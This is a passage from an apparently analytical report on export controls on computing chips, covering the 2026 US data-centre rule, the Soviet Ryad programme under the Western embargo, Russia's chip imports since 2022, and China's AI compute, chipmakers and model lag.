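A company could still divide its work among data centres, so the rule counts centres together if they are linked to share resources and balance workloads. This covers the arrangements that matter most for training a large model. The rule is less effective against a company that runs many separate experiments or serves a finished model to users, because that work can easily be split among unconnected sites.

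The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence once the compute it supplies passes the threshold, even if the operator was not a party to the original export. Operators that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not may face restrictions on future exports.

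BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user, because it saw less danger in them. The exemption spares an important business use, but it brings back the problem of verifying claims of civilian use. An operator would have to monitor its customer's work fairly closely to know when the exemption stopped applying.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the parties to the sale report it. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, this list does not limit how many chips each country may buy.

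BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. It needs leverage of this kind because data centres in Malaysia operate under Malaysian law, and their operators may know much more about their customers than American officials do. But the threat could also make it harder to get help from the governments whose customs officers and police have to investigate.

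The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step". But the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule's position on the legality of earlier rentals as "contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong argument that they were following the government's advice.

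Within about two weeks of the rule, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licences. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train more models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished ones. More of their training would then depend on chips inside China, including smuggled ones.

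### Who holds the pen

The Megaspeed case exposed a dispute within the administration over enforcement. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict the company for months. He blamed the delay on Commerce, which he said "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

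The Entity List committee can add a name by majority vote, so these departments may have had enough votes. If Treasury took part, State, Defense and Treasury had three of the five votes. Without Treasury, State and Defense had two of four and would have needed Energy. Either way, Commerce could slow a decision the other departments supported, because it chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listing.

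On 16 November, Trump offered a different explanation, suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump said he understood both sides. If his explanation is right, the delay had more to do with the President's diplomacy than with Lutnick's reluctance to regulate Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation.

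Bessent's position was hard to follow. On 13 November he said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", although Trump had approved the more capable H200 eleven months earlier. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), he said a week later that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. He therefore objected to Megaspeed and the newest chips, but did not want to end the licensed trade.

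Even an agency that wanted to act quickly would have had trouble covering the whole market on BIS's budget. In fiscal year 2025, BIS had about $191 million for licensing and enforcement across every kind of dual-use product. The administration asked for about $303 million for fiscal year 2026, and Congress provided about $235 million.

Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that exported goods are where they should be. One person could inspect only a few of the region's data centres in a year, which is part of the appeal of checking a chip's location remotely. The November rule also calls for checks on the data centres' customers, mostly by the operators, who profit from renting to them.

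## What the controls did to Soviet and Russian computing

The Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States, and worse ones. That doesn't prove that the Western embargo worked, because the Soviet Union might have fallen behind anyway. What matters is the difference between two lags:

effect of the controls = actual lag − lag without the controls

Records from the period give a fair picture of how far Soviet computing lagged. How far it would have lagged without the controls has to be inferred, and the best clues come from what Soviet organisations did with Western technology when they could get it.

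### The size of the gap

The best counts come from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) and, for 1972, the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973):

| Computers | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Built from 1955 to 1969 | 5,200 | 90,000 |
| Built in 1970 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Built in 1972 | 1,300 | More than 20,000 |
| In use, about 1972 | 8,500 | More than 100,000 |

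CIA analysts compiled the Soviet production figures model by model from scattered reports and known installations, and filled the gaps by estimating what each factory could make. The totals are rough, but their errors could hardly explain a twentyfold difference.

Soviet computers were also less reliable. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most widely used model for data processing, ran for an average of 20 hours before failing, while comparable American machines ran for several hundred. The small Mir-1 cost 50,000 roubles, and an American machine that could do nearly the same job cost about $5,000.

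The most powerful Soviet computer in regular production was the BESM-6. According to the CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities*, it did arithmetic nearly as fast as Control Data's CDC 6400, but overall it was closer to the older CDC 3600. A small memory and poor tape drives limited it, so how it compared with an American machine depended on the job. Measured by processing data rate, the Cyber 76 that Carter refused to the Soviet weather service in 1977 equaled more than 50 BESM-6s.

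The gap was still wide in the 1980s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when American and Soviet customers first received equivalent civilian products. The American lead was at least three years in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic discs. Analysts thought counting quality and production volume would add several more years. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

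### A gap that opened early

Soviet engineers began close behind the West. Their first electronic computer to store its own program, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into series production.

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes the American lead as overwhelming by the mid-1960s. Goodman, who later led the Stanford study behind the 1990s thresholds, traced much of the lag to Soviet choices. Soviet engineers favoured analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages or currents. These machines suited scientific calculation, and Soviet industry could supply the parts, but they were poor at handling records and text, which became the largest use of computers in the West.

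American companies that sold cash registers and adding machines already had salesmen, repairmen and office customers. The Soviet Union had no comparable industry. Its military could have demanded better computers but gave them a low priority. The M-20, which the military used, went into production around 1958 with vacuum tubes, and a transistor version did not appear until late 1964. By the end of 1963, IBM had built more than 14,000 transistorised computers in its 1400 series.

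The Soviet Union made little use of the access it had to Western technology, which is stronger evidence than the dates against the view that the embargo caused the lag. The embargo was strict in these years, so the dates alone would also fit that view. Knowledge of the transistor had spread quickly through the West, and Soviet specialists read Western journals. They could have had much more contact with Western engineers, but their own government restricted their travel. Other political restrictions stopped the technology they did obtain from spreading inside the country.

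### The decision to copy IBM

In the 1960s Soviet planners wanted to use computers to manage the economy, which required a family of compatible machines. In such a family, a program written for a small model also runs on the larger ones, so a railway yard that outgrows its computer can keep its software. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to office work. Goodman doubted that factories ever made more than 1,000 of the machines.

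IBM announced its 360 family of computers in 1964 and had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet government announced a new family, Ryad, in December 1967 and pressed its East European allies to join. According to a later CIA study, the final decision to follow IBM's design came in about 1969. Some engineers found copying degrading, but East Germany was already doing it, and it would let Soviet engineers avoid the risk of an untried design and use the world's largest collection of programs.

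The Ryad's designers built machines that followed the same instructions as IBM's and connected to other equipment in the same way, so that IBM's software would run on them. They did not copy IBM's circuits part by part. Even this approach proved hard, and by August 1973 the programme was at least three years late. Planners had meant to start series production in 1970. They apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred.

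In 1967 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, a leading Soviet computer scientist, estimated the cost of Ryad at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official 1973 exchange rate. IBM had spent about $5 billion developing the original. Soviet sources said that 300,000 people were working on Ryad in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, when the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000.

By 1979 the Soviet bloc had several thousand Ryads in operation. For the first time, users could generally get disc storage and Cyrillic printers. The bloc's engineers had also adapted IBM's operating systems, which made it possible to use software that had taken IBM and its customers tens of thousands of working years to write. Goodman thought the West had no effective way to withhold that software. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and several East European countries had legally bought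 IBM machines with the programs and manuals.

The Soviet Union based its main computer family, Ryad, on a design that IBM was already replacing. IBM introduced its 370 series in 1970, before the first Ryad prototypes went on display. Soviet engineers then set out to copy the 370, and by the end of 1978 they had prototypes of at least three models.

Cappiello regards this choice as a turning point. In a 1967 resolution, the Soviet leadership made imported computers part of its plan to expand production. She argues that it abandoned much original research to do so. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, who said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

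She probably overstates how much the Soviet Union gave up. Ryad used only a fraction of the country's known capacity for making computers, and other teams kept working on military and scientific machines. Some of these machines also followed American designs. The Elbrus-1, a large scientific computer, seemed to be patterned on the Burroughs B7700, which the United States denied to China in 1975.

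Copying IBM's design could also succeed. Its most successful users outside IBM were Japanese companies, which sold compatible machines in competition with IBM. They had customers who could buy from other suppliers, a strong electronics industry and open contact with American firms. The Soviet Union had none of these, which suggests that its difficulties came less from the decision to copy than from the industry that did the copying.

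### What the embargo kept out

The embargo probably did the most damage in chip production. Ryad computers needed integrated circuits, or chips, and Soviet factories could not make enough good ones. The CIA estimated that 3,000 of the simplest Ryads would require 50 to 60 million chips a year. Total Soviet output in 1972 was 30 to 40 million, and military equipment had priority for the best of them.

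The embargo withheld some equipment that the Soviet Union badly wanted and could not easily make. Soviet buyers tried repeatedly to import complete chip factories but had not succeeded by 1973, although they acquired individual machines, legally and illegally, from the United States, Britain, France and Japan. The American government also refused an application to export two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disc packs. Every Ryad site needed disc storage, and Soviet production of it in 1972 was negligible.

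One purchase that did go through shows that a foreign factory might have helped only a little. A Japanese company built a complete plant in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a durable type used in missiles, and handed it over in December 1976. The contract included documents detailed enough for Soviet engineers to build duplicates of the plant. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but according to the CIA it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of capacity. The cause was poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

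The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it delivered the plant, so Soviet buyers had acquired a modern factory for a product that was going out of date. One plant's first months are too little evidence to judge what a chip factory would have achieved, but making chips requires purer materials and tighter control than making plated wire.

Even without controls, the Soviet Union would probably not have bought American computers in large numbers. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that a shortage of hard currency limited communist countries' purchases more than export controls did. It listed computers among the exceptions, because Soviet planners gave them priority when allocating hard currency. But in the early 1970s a senior Soviet official, Dzhermen Gvishiani, said his country was not interested in simply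 buying computers, even on credit. The CIA expected Soviet buyers to ask for production equipment and a limited number of very large computers.

### Quotas, repairs and secrecy

Many problems with Soviet computers began after they left the factory. The plan rewarded factory managers mainly for the number of central processors they produced, less for printers and disc drives, and hardly at all for service. A customer with a broken machine could wait a year for a part that an American customer would get in hours or days.

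Users repaired and altered the machines themselves, so two computers of the same model might not run the same program. Goodman cites a Soviet press report about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that kept its Ryad in a room without air conditioning. The machine overheated and worked three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. An older computer at a branch of the institute had stood idle for years.

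The CIA's 1985 assessment gave nine main reasons for the Soviet lag, and Western export controls were not among them. The reasons included secrecy between institutes, poor incentives for managers to take risks, designs that factories could not produce, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. The analysts did think that acquiring a complete factory or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap for a while, so they believed the controls had some effect.

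Soviet organisations also competed for the machines that got through. Galeev and Sastry found that these organisations often outbid each other, and that ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical models. This wasted money and effort, and scarce machines did not necessarily go where they were most useful. But the competition cannot explain much of the overall gap, because by 1973 the Soviet Union had imported about 200 computers from the West, little more than 2 per cent of those in use.

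### Did CoCom work?

Galeev and Sastry conclude that the embargo worked "for all intents and purposes". They also stress that members enforced the rules badly and that the Soviet Union made poor use of what it acquired. That poor use weakens their verdict, because a country that uses technology poorly would probably have lagged without an embargo.

Cappiello argues that policies on both sides widened the gap "far more dramatically than anticipated". In her account, the damage came partly from relaxing the controls. Soviet leaders voted to rely on foreign technology within months of the American decision to license simple computer production lines for Eastern Europe. They then depended on suppliers who could still refuse them the best equipment. The order of events supports her account but does not prove that one decision caused the other. The success of the IBM 360 gave Ryad's planners sufficient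 reason to rely on foreign technology, and the production lines on offer were for much simpler machines.

A National Academies panel reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). It judged that Soviet dual-use technology was on average five to ten years behind the West's and was not catching up. It thought that relying on dated Western equipment might have kept the gap open or even widened it, particularly in computing. It also doubted that an influx of Western technology would close much of the gap while the West kept innovating.

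The panel's view is compatible with the CIA's 1986 estimate that Soviet chips would have been another decade behind without Western technology, though the two seem to conflict. Imported equipment can help keep a country from falling further behind without helping it catch up.

The embargo's effect therefore varied greatly by user, and it mattered most to scientists who needed the largest computers. An American company first delivered a supercomputer in 1976, and in late 1984 the CIA still did not expect a Soviet equivalent before 1985. Without the embargo, a Soviet laboratory with the money could have bought one years earlier. An ordinary factory would have gained little from a better supply of computers without spare parts, programs and people to run them.

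Military users, the embargo's main target, may have suffered less than civilians. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military projects, and that the shortages affected other users. The National Academies panel found that Soviet weapons in the field were often as modern as Western ones, even though the technology behind them lagged. However, the CIA expected weak computers to limit missile defence and large command systems, which needed the kinds of computer the Soviet Union was worst at making.

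### What it cost the United States

The same panel published the best-known estimate of what the controls cost the United States. It estimated that national security controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The economist William Finan, who prepared the estimate, included administrative expenses, lost sales and reduced research.

The largest item was $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries, compared with $1.4 billion in lost sales to communist countries. A West German factory that bought an American machine might have to wait for a licence and later ask Washington's permission to resell it, so a Japanese machine could be less trouble. In the panel's survey of 170 companies, about half said they had lost sales because of export controls.

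The total is easy to criticise. Losing a $1 million sale makes a country less than $1 million poorer, because the company can use some of the same workers and materials to make something else. Some of the evidence also came from companies that disliked the controls. The total covers all controlled dual-use goods, so the share due to computers is unknown.

A 1985 Pentagon study estimated how much money Western technology saved the Soviet Union and how much the West then had to spend to counter new Soviet weapons. The National Academies panel found the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing. Neither the Pentagon nor the panel put a value on what the embargo had prevented, which a government would need to know to judge whether the cost was worthwhile.

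### Russia's imports since 2022

When the United States imposed the controls of February 2022, Russia had very little advanced chipmaking of its own, so it had to import nearly every modern chip it used. The companies behind its best-known processors, Baikal and Elbrus, relied on TSMC, which stopped supplying them after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Customs records show that the imports recovered quickly. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported about $2.5 billion of semiconductor goods in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues at the school found that Russian imports of a wider group of goods that matter on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level in the first ten months of 2023.

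The routes by which chips reached Russia changed more than the total it imported. Nikkei Asia, a Japanese news magazine, examined large Russian purchases of American-branded chips between the invasion and the end of 2022. It found that three-quarters of the shipments came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

Russian buyers also paid more. BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported in 2025 that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar Chinese goods sold to other countries rose by 9 per cent. At that price, the same amount of money buys only a little over half as many goods. Import totals in dollars can therefore hide a substantial fall in quantity, and studies that report only value tend to understate the controls' effect.

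Customs data have other limits. A broad category such as "processors and controllers" can cover both washing machine parts and server chips. The records also miss goods that smugglers describe falsely, and they do not show the final user.

Taking apart captured weapons can show more directly what the Russian military uses. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, most of them from American companies. The Kyiv researchers later analysed about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons and attributed 72 per cent to US-based companies.

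These studies are strong evidence that Russian weapons designers depend on Western parts, but weaker evidence that the controls failed. A chip in a missile fired in 2022 may have entered Russia legally years earlier, and a manufacturer's name on a part does not show who sold it. Most such parts are also cheap and ordinary, and a missile can fly without anything like an AI chip, so the parts are poor evidence of how much computing power Russia has.

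### Russia's AI computing capacity

Before the war, Russian companies openly bought American AI chips. In November 2021 seven Russian systems were on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The highest-ranked was Chervonenkis, which the internet company Yandex had built with about 1,600 of Nvidia's A100s. Running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, it would need about 16 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

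Later purchases may have given Russia far more computing power. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that trade records showed an Indian pharmaceutical company sending Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, between April and August of that year. Each server can hold eight H100s. If all of them held eight, the shipment contained about 8,900 chips, with nearly 18 times the 16-bit speed of Chervonenkis. That many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 11 months.

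The calculation gives only a possible scale. A server's model number does not prove which chips are inside, and trade records do not show whether the buyer connected the machines into one system. The Top500 is little help either, because owners choose whether to submit their computers, and a Russian company that buys through intermediaries has good reason not to. Any total for Russia in 2025 or 2026 is therefore a guess. A few purchases on the scale Bloomberg reported would make an estimate based on the pre-war machines badly wrong.

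Russian developers have also reduced their need for computing power by starting from foreign models. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Like Ryad's engineers, these developers can use software that took others far more resources to create, and the United States has no practical way to withhold it. Adapting Qwen takes far fewer chips than training it did, so the quality of a Russian model does not reliably indicate how many chips its developer has.

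## What the controls did to Chinese computing

Russia imports nearly all its advanced chips, but China designs and makes some of its own. Controls can therefore slow Chinese computing by withholding foreign chips and, at the same time, help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitors.

### Ten years behind

In October 1975, while American officials were deciding whether China could have a Cyber 172, the CIA judged Chinese computers "only as effective as US computers of ten years ago", as Gong reports. It also found that the Chinese industry relied heavily on foreign technology.

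The agency had said nearly the same three years earlier. According to the CIA's *China* (1972), the fastest Chinese computer in regular production performed about 100,000 operations per second, a speed between those of two IBM models from 1961 and 1963. Workers assembled most machines by hand in batches of three to six. The agency expected China to make at most 70 computers that year, whereas American companies had made more than 20,000 in 1971.

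If both judgements were right, Chinese computers had improved about as fast as American ones for three years without catching up. But the analysts may simply have repeated their earlier conclusion.

The embargo was only one possible cause of the lag. China had begun regular production of computers in 1962, using Soviet designs. Its printers and tape drives were poor because its precision engineering was weak. It had also imported about 50 computers from Japan and Western Europe in eight years, so the embargo did not keep out ordinary machines. Integrated circuits were a more serious problem, since Chinese factories could make them only in laboratory quantities. Western controls on production equipment probably made this problem harder to fix.

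After Washington raised the performance limits on computer exports in 1996, American sales to China of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 million theoretical operations per second rose from 23 that year to 123 in 1997. Despite this easier access, China still had almost no high-performance computer industry of its own, and its engineers built their fastest machines from American processors.

### The Intel refusal and TaihuLight

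On 18 February 2015 the US government put a Chinese military university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had used American processors to build Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that the government acted because it believed the machines were helping with work on nuclear explosives. The rule promised case-by-case review, but eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported that the government was blocking sales by Intel and Nvidia.

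Sixteen months later Sunway TaihuLight, at a different centre in Wuxi, took first place in the Top500 ranking with Chinese processors. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, the ranking's test of 64-bit arithmetic, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. Matheny and Flynn later cited it as a case in which an American refusal led China to make a substitute.

The timing does not fit that account well. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that the refusal probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable, because its builders already planned to use the new Chinese chip. The same organisation had built a smaller machine in 2011 with an older chip from that family. Sixteen months would also have been very little time to design a processor, manufacture 41,000 copies and assemble the machine.

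Tianhe-2 is a better test because the refusal applied to it directly. Feldman reports that observers had expected an upgrade with Intel processors to bring it to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Its builders instead developed a Chinese accelerator, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 at 61 petaflops. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by at least two years but not prevented it.

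Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps to compile the Top500, told the supercomputing conference SC16 in 2016 that China had responded to the refusal by investing heavily in research and replacing Intel's processors with its own designs. In *International HPC Activities*, he summed up the new attitude as "Anything but from the US". China's five-year plan called for a much faster computer without any American chips, but one of the three Chinese teams was apparently still considering processors from AMD, an American company.

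TaihuLight showed that China could design a fast processor and make it work in a very large system. But it was weaker than its ranking suggested. Its processor could do about 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with seven for Intel's equivalent. On a second test, which depends more on memory, it reached only 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak. Programs ran poorly until engineers rewrote them. For one atmosphere model, ten people turned 20,000 lines of code into 100,000.

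China has since fixed much of that weakness. Its LineShine computer took first place in the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in November, at 2.198 exaflops (2,198 petaflops), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, reports that it uses Chinese processors and is about 21 per cent faster than El Capitan, the fastest American machine. Both reports come from Chinese state media, but the results are from the public ranking. On the memory test, LineShine and El Capitan each reached about 1 per cent of their Linpack speed, so LineShine does not share TaihuLight's particular handicap.

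LineShine belongs to the Shenzhen supercomputing centre, one of the centres that BIS put on the Entity List in April 2021. The same rule (Federal Register, 2021) listed the Shanghai organisation that designed TaihuLight's processor. China built the world's fastest computer for 64-bit work despite five years of restrictions.

But LineShine is a single state project, so, like TaihuLight, it is limited evidence about the mass production of AI chips. China's share of the systems on the Top500 list fell from about a third in 2016 to 18 of 500 in November 2026, but participation is voluntary, so the list is not a reliable measure of how much computing power China has.

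### China's share of AI compute

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Feith cites an estimate that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Epoch AI, a research group, put the world total at more than 15 million around that time, so China had roughly 13 per cent.

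Pilz and colleagues (2025) reached a similar estimate by a different method. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, they compiled a list of known AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the clusters' combined performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent. The list covers only a small part of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their clusters. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise put the two countries' combined share of the compute for frontier AI at about 90 per cent.

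The controls caused only part of that difference. American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones. Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone, while Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, promised about $53 billion over three years. Even without the controls, China would probably have had much less compute than the United States.

Some of the gap in spending, however, is due to the controls, which limited what Chinese companies could buy. In November 2025 Tencent said it would invest less that year than it had planned because of the supply of AI chips.

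### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Estimates of Huawei's output vary because the company does not publish it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output.

Feith cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips and American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million. Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 Huawei 910Cs fits within the Huawei range, since it would equal about 129,000 B300s by total processing performance (TPP).

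Huawei's output for the year would add between 140,000 and 570,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese stock of about 2 million, depending on whether the conversion uses 16-bit speed or TPP. American production would at least double the world's stock. Unless Chinese companies import or rent many more chips, their share of world compute will fall even as Huawei expands.

Even these figures overstate what China can make by itself. Many of Huawei's recent chips contain the dies that Sophgo ordered from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory that Huawei bought abroad before the 2024 restriction. As both stocks run out, output will depend more on Chinese factories.

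Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, went on sale in early 2026. Its announced speed of one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of about 8,000, down from about 12,000 for the older 910C. The new chip handles short numbers better, which helps when running finished models, but Feith notes that it still lags the H100 from 2022.

He estimates Nvidia's lead at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027, but the first figure needs some care. The B300's TPP is about five times the 910C's and seven times the 950PR's, but that reflects its 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the B300 is only about three times as fast as the 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize estimates of Nvidia's progress, which can be nearly double what they should be when they mix speeds for longer and shorter number formats.

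Other Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly from a small base. Cambricon, which designs AI chips in Beijing, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier. This growth is good evidence that demand has moved to domestic suppliers, but weaker evidence of quality, because many of Cambricon's customers could not buy Nvidia's best chips or were under pressure not to.

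### The chips China was allowed to buy

For the first two years of the controls, Chinese companies bought the permitted chips eagerly. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter when the United States stopped their sale, most of it before the new licence requirement took effect in April.

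After Washington reversed that decision in July 2025, the Chinese government became the obstacle to sales. At the end of the month it summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which the company denied, and then discouraged firms from buying the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

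The H200 fared similarly at first, with no deliveries by April 2026. Feith suggests that some companies may have been getting better chips through smuggling, foreign purchases or remote access, which would have reduced their need for licensed H200s.

But once both governments let the trade proceed, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under license in one quarter. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. A year of sales at that rate would have given China roughly as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

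The earlier refusals to buy are therefore better evidence of Beijing's policy than of what companies needed. They also complicate the case for the controls, because Beijing's own choice caused part of China's recent shortage. The American restrictions probably influenced that choice, since it is risky to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off without warning.

### The gap between models

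Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time by comparing when each country first reached a given level:

lag = date a Chinese model reaches a score − date an American model first reached it

Epoch AI applied this method to an index that combines many tests and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

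These figures suggest that the lag is steady rather than growing, but they depend on which tests the evaluators choose. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, and release dates don't show how long a company has had a model internally.

A single skill can show a wider gap than an index does. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

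| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not get the same performance from them. Kimi K3 was well ahead of the best earlier model that anyone could download. On the whole of the first benchmark, which also gives credit for partial success, it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for its predecessor.

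A lag of seven or eight months is somewhat shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. At *Rosetta Stone*'s rate of algorithmic progress, a sixfold gain each year, the expected delay is

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln 6

If the American advantage is fivefold, based on the shares that Pilz and colleagues found, the delay would be about 11 months. The difference between 11 months and eight could mean little, because national totals are only a rough guide to what one laboratory can use. It could also mean that Chinese developers have other ways to catch up.

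One of those ways is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Chip controls do little to prevent this. Feith says Chinese laboratories use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict controls, but if its account is right, part of their progress depended on computing that an American company had already done.

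### What DeepSeek and others say limits them

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best publicly available American one and became the best-known argument against the controls. R1 was based on V3, which the company had trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

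V3's training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion words or parts of words

This is about a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. DeepSeek saved compute by using only a small part of the model for each word and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for communication. The American limit on link speed thus left less of the chip for computation, but good engineers could work within it.

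Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success with it exposed a weakness in the first rule. That success is weaker evidence about the stricter limits that followed, because DeepSeek already had its chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their models and use of data were less efficient. In December 2025 the company wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading American models because it had used less compute in training.

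Chinese chips have not yet solved DeepSeek's shortage of computing capacity. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing capacity limited how much use of the larger version it could support. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity.

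Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, described a similar problem in January 2026. He said American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. His account matches the economic model in which a shortage of chips slows the search for better algorithms.

Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages are specific and fit the figures for Huawei's output. Companies that want better chips have an incentive to complain, but these executives also face pressure to praise domestic technology, and admitting that they depend on Nvidia is awkward for them.

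### What happened to the companies

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere have measured the cost to American suppliers. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied US companies whose Chinese customers the government had placed under export controls. They compared each supplier's share price with what movements in the wider market would have predicted:

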